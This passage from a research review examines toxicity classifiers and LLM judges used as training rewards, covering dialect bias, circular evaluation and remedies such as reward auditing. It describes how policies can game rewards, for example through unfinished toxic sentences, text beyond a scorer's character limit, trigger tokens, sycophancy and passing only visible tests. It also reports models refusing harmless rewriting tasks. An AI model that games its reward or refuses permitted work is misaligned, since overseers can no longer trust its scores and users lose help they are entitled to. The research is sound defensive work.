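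Filtering also hurt predictions of tweets in African-American English more than those in white-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. The original model was already worse at predicting African-American English, with a loss of 5.53 compared with 4.77 for white-aligned English.

#### A dialect gap that human raters did not find

Perspective scored 27.9% of the tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of those in white-aligned English. When the researchers used the tweets as prompts, the models' continuations showed a similar gap in automatic scores, but not in human ratings:

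| Measure | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability, original model | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity probability, strictest filter | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Average human rating, original model | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average human rating, strictest filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The automatic scores may exaggerate the difference between dialects, but the human test, with only 100 continuations per model and dialect, was too small to show whether they do. If all prompts were alike, probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean that 5.0% and 3.5% of single continuations are toxic. The standard error of the difference in human ratings was about 4.5 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a real gap of 1.5 points.

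#### Why a small change in loss proves little

A model can nearly stop writing about a group while its loss hardly changes. Suppose a filter accepts a text with probability *c*, which is never below a minimum ε. The new probability of the text is its old probability times *c*, divided by the average acceptance rate. Since that rate is at most 1, the loss per token of a text with *n* tokens can rise by at most

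−ln(ε) / *n*

With ε = 0.01 and 100 tokens, this limit is 0.046, so a biased filter could make harmless texts about a group almost 100 times rarer with little effect on the loss.

The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the penalty's weight is 0.05 and a classifier's bias lowers a text's reward by 0.2, the best policy makes that text about 55 times (e⁴) rarer relative to similar texts. For a 100-token text, this adds only 0.04 to the loss per token.

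Ratings of writing quality can also miss the problem, because they cover only what a model still writes. Welbl and colleagues found little difference in how grammatical and comprehensible people considered the detoxified models' texts.

#### The same pattern with other methods

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested PPLM, DAPT, GeDi and an output filter on GPT-2 Medium. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, on tweets that Perspective rated harmless. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities. The true effect may be larger, because the test left out harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly rates as toxic.

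Stronger detoxification widened the perplexity gap between dialects. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and GeDi at high strength raised this ratio to almost 400. That setting is extreme, but the ratio also rose with the other methods whose perplexity the researchers measured.

Xu and colleagues then gave the models 50 prompts in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of plain GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but text quality fell more for prompts in African-American English, where every detoxified model tended to change the subject. Raters who don't know a dialect may judge its fluency poorly, but this would not easily explain why they noticed more changes of subject.

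The paper attributes these losses to the training labels. It says that identity terms are associated with toxic labels, and that annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. The four methods work very differently but all learned from the same comments, which supports this explanation. A stronger test would repeat the experiment with less biased labels.

### Would a less biased classifier avoid the losses?

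Welbl and colleagues suggest that less biased classifiers could avoid the trade-off. Faal and colleagues designed the reward for Reinforce-Detoxify with this aim and tested the trained policy on the openings of Wikipedia sentences about different groups. The table shows the results before and after training.

| Prompts about | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.525 → 0.223 | 71 → 78 |
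| Men | 0.493 → 0.215 | 73 → 76 |
| European Americans | 0.462 → 0.214 | 84 → 83 |
| African Americans | 0.499 → 0.220 | 83 → 78 |
| Asian Americans | 0.455 → 0.220 | 81 → 79 |
| Latino Americans | 0.505 → 0.233 | 81 → 74 |
| Religions | 0.493 → 0.243 | 71 → 95 |

Measured toxicity fell by about half for every group, and the gap between African and European Americans almost closed. Perplexity rose sharply only for religion. That result is uncertain because the paper reports the same GPT-2 perplexity (71.18) for prompts about women and prompts about religion, which may be a copying error.

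The results are encouraging, but they don't show that the less biased reward caused them. Faal and colleagues found that their classifier detected toxic comments better than an ordinary one, but they did not train a policy on the ordinary one for comparison. Perspective scored the policy's text, so the policy could also have improved its results by avoiding identity terms.

These perplexity figures also describe the policy's own text, whereas Xu and colleagues measured how well a model predicts tweets by other people. A policy that fluently changes the subject would do well on this measure, and some published examples suggest this happened. The policy continued "Two Asian girls are talking about" with text about a film studio, and "I am 99 percent sure it was someone being" with text about an adviser responsible for a team's budget. The paper prints only five such examples, so they can't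 show how common the problem was.

Without the KL penalty, the failure was obvious because most continuations ended by repeating a word or phrase over and over. A subtler loss of content would be easier to miss in the mostly readable text that the policy wrote with the penalty.

### Circular evaluation

If one classifier both selects the training data and grades the resulting model, its mistakes can look like progress. Suppose 5% of a model's harmless texts mention a certain group, and the classifier wrongly flags 40% of them, or 2% of all harmless texts. A training filter based on the same classifier removes many texts that mention the group, and the new model mentions it half as often. The share of harmless texts that the classifier flags then falls from 2% to 1%. A researcher who sees only the scores would conclude that the model had become less toxic, when it had only come to mention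 the group less often.

Hartmann and colleagues describe this kind of circularity in their review of research with Perspective. Researchers used its scores to label training data for classifiers and for methods that steer language models, such as DExperts. They then evaluated the results with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled, such as RealToxicityPrompts. Others used Perspective to filter language models' training data. A model that shares Perspective's biases does well in tests that use Perspective's scores, because those scores reflect the same biases.

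The review documents how researchers used the tool but does not measure how much the circularity distorted results. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for a self-reinforcing loop is qualitative. The human ratings of the detoxified 1.4-billion-parameter model come closer to measuring that distortion, because Perspective supplied both the model's strictest filter and its automatic scores.

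How much a filter distorts the training data depends heavily on the classifier and the threshold. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to samples of web pages and counted how many mentions of named people each removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Classifier trained on Jigsaw's data (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% |
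| List of banned words | 2.3% | 4.2% |

Perspective removed little and treated the groups almost equally, including men and women from post-colonial backgrounds. The other two filters removed mentions of women much more often. Part of the difference comes from pornographic actors, who made up an unusually large share of the women removed.

This result limits but doesn't refute the claim that filtering with Perspective silences minorities. A threshold of 0.8 is far less strict than 0.05, which removed 78% of documents in the earlier study. The count also covers only people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and doesn't measure how filtering affects dialects or words such as "gay".

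### Checking gains with human comparisons

Human comparisons can test a falling toxicity score without relying on another classifier. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) reduced toxicity by weakening neurons inside language models whose activity distinguishes toxic sentences from harmless ones. Their method, AURA, multiplies a neuron's output by 1 − 2(AUC − 0.5) if its AUC is above 0.5, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The AUC measures how well that neuron alone separates the two kinds of sentence. A neuron with an AUC of 0.75 keeps half its output, and one with an AUC of 1 keeps none.

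For the automatic evaluation, the researchers replaced Perspective with an open RoBERTa classifier. This made the results easier to reproduce but left some of the circularity, because both the classifier and the choice of neurons relied on Jigsaw's data. They therefore also had five people compare each pair of continuations, one with AURA and one without, for 100 prompts per model. The table shows four of the seven models.

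| Model | Toxicity probability | AURA less toxic / more toxic | AURA more coherent / less coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 → 0.289 | 28% / 23% | 29% / 30% |
| Falcon 7B | 0.382 → 0.180 | 44% / 10% | 8% / 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.380 → 0.173 | 37% / 12% | 10% / 39% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 → 0.218 | 37% / 10% | 7% / 50% |

Across all seven models, people found the text with AURA less toxic in 35% of comparisons, more toxic in 14% and equally toxic in 51%. The method therefore reduced toxicity that people notice. For GPT-2 XL, however, the difference was five points in 100 comparisons, which could easily be due to chance. The paper marks this result as statistically significant, but the test it used only checks whether the three answers were equally common.

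In the same comparisons, people on average found the text with AURA less coherent with the prompt in 32% of cases and more coherent in 14%. The automatic checks showed little sign of this for Mistral 7B. Its average score on common-sense questions stayed at 57.2%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia rose only from 6.2 to 7.0.

### Do current models show the same losses?

More recent evidence shows related biases in reward models, which score answers for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of these models on 1,843 prompts with good and bad answers, using rules to translate the text into African-American English. All 17 models were worse at picking the better answer in the translated text, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model preferred a refusal when someone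 asked for a partner's phone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred an answer that revealed a PIN when the question was in African-American English.

All 17 models also scored the translated answers lower than the originals. Awkward translation may explain part of this, since speakers of the dialect had rated texts from one of the two translation methods only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But on pairs of texts written by people, six models significantly favoured mainstream English and nine favoured African-American English.

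Even when the prompt was in African-American English, every reward model favoured an answer in mainstream English. A policy trained on such rewards would learn to avoid the dialect, though users may not always mind. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African-American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less desirable than one that used standard English.

Current language models can also fail by refusing harmless tasks. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech without the hate, and they refused between 3% and 32% of the requests. They refused most often when the text attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. A polite refusal would get a low toxicity score, even though the user asked for help making a text less toxic. A workaround based on translation cut the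 refusal rate from 11.78% to 1.09%, so the models could do most of the tasks they had refused.

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) still lists misjudged dialects, reclaimed slurs and the suppression of legitimate speech about identity among the main ethical concerns, but it adds no new measurements. The newer experiments cover reward models and refusals but do not test whether training on a toxicity score makes a current model worse at handling text by or about particular groups. The direct evidence of this effect still comes from models from 2021.

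## Which measures make a toxicity reward more reliable?

No known method protects a reward against every kind of error. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every method against only one kind of error. Only seven studies tested a method against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models, and mostly in mathematics or code.

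### Complete sentences and longer outputs

The easiest measure is to change the text given to the classifier. Longer continuations without unfinished sentences probably caused fewer false alarms in Welbl and colleagues' evaluation, and the same change could make a reward more reliable.

Removing the unfinished sentence before scoring is safe in an evaluation, but in training a policy could raise its reward by leaving a toxic sentence without a full stop, because the classifier would not score that sentence. It is safer to let the policy write until the sentence ends and to penalise texts that never reach an end.

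Each word has less influence on the score in a longer output, but it is also easier to offset an insult with harmless text. Some classifiers ignore the end of a long text. With Perspective API's limit of 501 characters, text after that point could not affect a policy's reward. Researchers can check for such a limit by adding an insult to the end of a long text and seeing whether the score changes.

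### Guard models and language-model judges

Researchers can replace the toxicity classifier with a guard model or with a general language model prompted to rate texts (a "judge"). Judges have mostly done better than the older classifiers in recent tests.

For *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 15 people rate the toxicity of each of 521 sentences from 1 to 7. They compared Perspective, Detoxify and 120 judge designs, which combined ten language models, three prompts and four rating scales. After conversion to the same scale, Detoxify's scores were on average 1.03 points too low and Perspective's were 0.82 too low. The judges' average bias was 0.16 points, or 0.21 with a short prompt without examples.

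This comparison favours the judges, because they were asked how toxic a sentence is, while Perspective and Detoxify estimate how likely readers are to object. The researchers rescaled that estimate to the range from 1 to 7. A constant bias in the scores also wouldn't matter in a reward.

Tests of yes-or-no decisions avoid the problem of converting scales. In one test from *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fan communities for romance games, DeepSeek-V3 found 80% of the toxic texts with a precision of 0.84, while Perspective found 58% with a precision of 0.37. GPT-4o found only 40%, so a language model doesn't always catch more than a classifier. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared automatic toxicity scores with human ratings in nine languages. Chinese was the only language in which a trained classifier outperformed all the language models, and GPT-4.1 mini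 did well in every language.

#### Error rates and calibration

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models and guard models on the same items from seven safety datasets. About 200 items came from each dataset, and half were harmful. The table shows results for some of the general models. The last column shows *J*, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. *J* is the factor that sets the speed of learning when errors are random.

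| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.08 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.73 |

If 1% of a policy's texts were toxic and GPT-5.4 mini had the same error rates as on the test items, only 8% of the texts it flagged would be toxic. Ordinary text should cause fewer false alarms, because some of the test items were written to provoke them.

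Each of the four guard models tested flagged fewer harmless items than the general models' average of 32.9%. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its safety policy covers only four types of harm. A guard model with such a gap, used as a reward, would give good scores to harmful text of the types it doesn't cover, and the model being trained could learn to write it.

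The guard models were also better calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.13 on datasets they had not trained on, compared with 0.205 for the general models. All six general models that Hu examined for calibration were overconfident. Dividing each model's logits by a constant between 2.7 and 9.0 reduced its calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. This correction did not help Surana's classifiers, whose best constant was 1.

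Dividing the logits by a positive constant changes the reward but not the order of two texts. Logits of 6 and 4 for "harmless" correspond to probabilities of 0.998 and 0.982. Divided by 4, the logits are 1.5 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.73. The larger difference in reward gives a clearer training signal about which text is better, but this helps only if the classifier ranked them correctly.

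#### The prompt as a source of error

In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) report much lower error rates for some of the same language models in recognising toxic sentences from ToxiGen, the dataset about minority groups.

| Model | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, without instruction training | 53.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 46.4% | 0.7% |
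| Phi-3.5 mini | 19.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.1% | 0% |

The instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless sentences here and 84.8% of harmless items in Hu's test. Different texts explain part of this gap, since ToxiGen was only one of Hu's seven datasets. But Hu also used a different prompt, which asked the model to choose between two lettered options and give a confidence rating. With that prompt, the model flagged a harmless ToxiGen sentence about coming out to one's parents. An error rate therefore depends on the model, prompt and texts together, and researchers can't assume it will hold in a new set-up.

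This supports the objection by Hartmann and colleagues that guard models and judges leave the definition of toxicity to whoever writes the prompt. Other choices matter too:

- Rating scale: changing only the scale shifted a judge's bias by up to 0.93 points in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiments. With a scale from −3 to 3, judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, perhaps because they read 0 as "neutral".
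- Amount of detail: longer prompts with examples reduced the average bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points.
- Order of the options: Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" in 12 combinations of model and dataset. In four of them, the model's main type of error switched between false alarms and misses. Rewording the instructions caused this in only one.

The prompt stays fixed within a single training run, so these differences become systematic errors that a policy can learn to exploit, rather than noise. Rewording the text being judged can also change the result, as Pinneri and Louizos found in their paraphrase tests. Their consistency training made such changes rarer and reduced calibration error by up to 40%. They did not test older classifiers, so their results don't show which kind of scorer is more stable.

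Despite these problems, a judge's verdicts can be good enough to train on. Zhang, Jiang and Zou had each model check its own output. Whenever a model wrote a word from its own list of warning signs, it judged whether the sentence was toxic and, if so, rewrote it. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of texts without a separate reward, to train each model to prefer the rewritten sentences.

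Perspective, which was not used in this training, classified 39.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs as toxic before training and 20.0% after. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share fell from 37.1% to 13.7%. Perplexity more than doubled for both models, which suggests that their writing became less fluent.

### Combining several scorers

Averaging several scorers reduces the errors that they don't share. Suppose each scorer's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two scorers' errors have a correlation of *c*. Each error then consists of a shared part with variance *c*σ² and an individual part with variance (1 − *c*)σ². Averaging *n* scorers divides the variance of the individual part by *n* but leaves the shared part unchanged:

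variance of the average's error = σ² [*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*]

The table shows the standard deviation of the error if σ is 0.05.

| Scorers | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| 9 | 0.017 | 0.037 | 0.048 |

Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.44 between judges. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all scorers share. If every scorer rates texts with a certain identity term 0.10 too high, so does their average. Combining Perspective with Detoxify would therefore help little, because both learned from Jigsaw's data.

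Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate shared errors from the quality that the judges are meant to measure. The version of their method that did best on toxicity works like this:

1. It collects all judges' scores for many texts and computes the inverse of their covariance matrix. This matrix shows which judges' scores are still related after the other judges are taken into account.
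2. It splits the matrix into two parts. One describes direct links between a few judges, and the other describes hidden factors that influence many judges at once.
3. It treats the strongest hidden factor as true quality (here, toxicity) and the others as confounders, such as length or style.
4. It weights the judges' scores by their connection to the quality factor.

The researchers tested this on Civil Comments with small language models as judges. CARE classified 77.8% of comments correctly, compared with 69.1% for a majority vote and 69.0% for a simple average. Dawid–Skene, an older method that estimates each judge's reliability but ignores confounders, reached 73.5%. A method that doesn't model confounders might therefore achieve about half of CARE's improvement over majority voting.

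CARE needs no human labels, but it assumes that true quality is the strongest factor the judges share. If they all react more strongly to swear words than to toxicity, CARE's scores will measure swearing instead of toxicity. A small set of human-rated texts can reveal this error. The same version of CARE did worse than majority voting on a dataset of human preferences (54.3% compared with 62.6%), so it isn't a safe default for every task. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody had tested it as a reward. Using it that way would take a lot of computation, because 11 to 20 models would have to score every text.

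### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know how often a yes-or-no reward is wrong, they can correct for it. As before, let *a* be the share of toxic texts that wrongly earn a reward of 1, and *b* the share of harmless texts that wrongly earn 0. The corrected reward is

(*r* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. Harmless texts then receive an average reward of 1 and toxic texts an average of 0, as they would with a perfect classifier. The correction also magnifies the noise, more than tripling it if *J* is 0.3.

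GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which would cancel this correction, so researchers apply it after the rescaling. If the error rates are the same for all texts, the correction changes the size of the updates but not their average direction.

A second method needs only *b*. During training, researchers send about 10% of the rejected outputs to a small second model to estimate how many were wrongly rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method raised a test score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker wrongly rejected certain answer formats. With the errors of real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The method failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even with the true error rates.

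For toxicity, a guard model or human raters could review a sample of flagged texts in the same way. The false-alarm rate would have to be estimated separately for texts that mention certain groups, because false alarms are more common for those texts. The rates would also have to be updated as the policy changes.

### Probability clamping

Reward models often learn from pairs of texts in which one is preferred. The model's probability of choosing the preferred text is the sigmoid of *r*₁ − *r*₂, where *r*₁ is the reward of the preferred text and *r*₂ that of the other. Ordinary training keeps pushing this probability towards 1, so a striking word that appears mostly in preferred texts can gain a very large reward.

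*Reverse Constitutional AI* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) limits the probability to between 0.4 and 0.6 when calculating the training loss. A probability of 0.6 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41, so a pair stops affecting training once its difference exceeds that value. This limit made the policy's text 15% more coherent.

This is weak evidence for toxicity rewards because the researchers were training a model to write toxic text for safety tests, and the same language model both ranked the training pairs and judged coherence. An ordinary clamp also flattens the loss below 0.4, so the reward model stops learning from the pairs it gets most wrong.

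### Adversarial reward auditing

Developers can also search for exploitable errors before the real training begins. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two models against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker is a language model trained to get high rewards without being detected. The Auditor is a small network that uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability *A* that a high reward is deserved.

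The Auditor learns from answers that people preferred and from suspicious answers that the Hacker produced. An answer counts as suspicious if it gets a higher reward than the preferred answer but differs from the rejected answer in an unusual way inside the reward model. In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on the reward multiplied by *A*^γ, where γ sets how strongly *A* lowers the reward. With γ = 1, a reward of 0.9 falls to 0.18 if *A* is 0.2.

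The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible tests without solving the programming task.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
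| PPO with averaged reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| PPO with reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| PPO with the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Averaging several reward models prevented about half of the increase in sycophancy and a third of the increase in gaming, which is consistent with the models sharing many errors. The Auditor prevented 93% of the increase in sycophancy and 73% of the increase in gaming, and it barely reduced helpfulness. Gaming was still almost five times as common as before training.

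Applying the method to toxicity would require a positive reward, because multiplying a negative reward by *A* raises it. For example, if an exploitative text has a reward of −2 and *A* is 0.1, its reward rises to −0.2. One minus the toxicity score avoids this problem, but a raw logit doesn't because it can be negative. The Auditor also stays fixed while the policy trains, so it may miss exploits that the Hacker never found.

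Such a search can be incomplete, as a related experiment shows. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that approved wrong answers if they contained certain tokens. After researchers retrained the judge on the tokens they had found, the average number of wrongly approved answers during GRPO fell from 655 to 42, and the policy no longer collapsed. But a new search found other tokens that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time.

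### Independent checks

Even with these measures, researchers still need to check the trained policy with something other than its reward. A second scorer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, so it should use a different model and different training data.

Human labels are most useful for two samples of the policy's own outputs. A sample of texts with high toxicity scores shows how many are false alarms, which became common after detoxification in Welbl and colleagues' study. A random sample of low-scoring texts can reveal toxicity that the classifier misses, including exploits, but this sample has to be large. If raters find nothing toxic in 300 low-scoring texts, as many as 1% of all such texts could still be toxic (at 95% confidence). Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates at the start and end of training, because they can change as the policy does.

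Occasional accurate rewards during training help only to a limited extent. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to overcome a plateau, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the text that triggered the false reward. Human raters could not label a policy's outputs at every second step.

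Using a fixed version of the scorer makes results comparable over time. For a judge, this means recording the exact model, prompt and rating scale. For benchmarks that keep adding models, Pozzobon and colleagues also recommend a control set, which is a fixed collection of texts that researchers rescore whenever they add a model. If its scores change, they should rescore all earlier models, and mark or remove any results they can't update. Researchers still need new samples to check how well the scorer handles a changed policy, because a control set only reveals changes in the scorer.

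The 5.9 million Perspective scores that Hartmann and colleagues published can serve as a reference after the API closes. Researchers can score the same texts with a new classifier and see where the scores differ. The archive contains identifiers and scores but no texts, so users must get these from the 77 original datasets, and some may no longer be available. Hartmann and colleagues recommend the archive only for historical comparisons. For new evaluations, they advise human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights alongside them.

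They also set out ten requirements for a successor to Perspective:

| Requirement | What the successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, dataset and metric, and keep a citable version |
| Validity | State what it measures and where that stops applying |
| Contextuality | Take into account who is speaking, who is targeted and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how far people agree |
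| Multilinguality | Report performance separately for each language |
| Independence | Be open-source and separate from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open its weights, training data and annotation rules to audits |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities |
| Accountability | Publish audit results and the changes made in response |
| Sustainability | Have several funders, so that it survives the loss of one |

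Hartmann and colleagues find no available classifier that is both reproducible and valid in this sense. Some requirements conflict with privacy, since judging a comment in context means collecting data about speakers and targets. Hartmann and colleagues did not build or test a successor, but they cite Dynabench as a precedent for shared ownership. It began at Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022.
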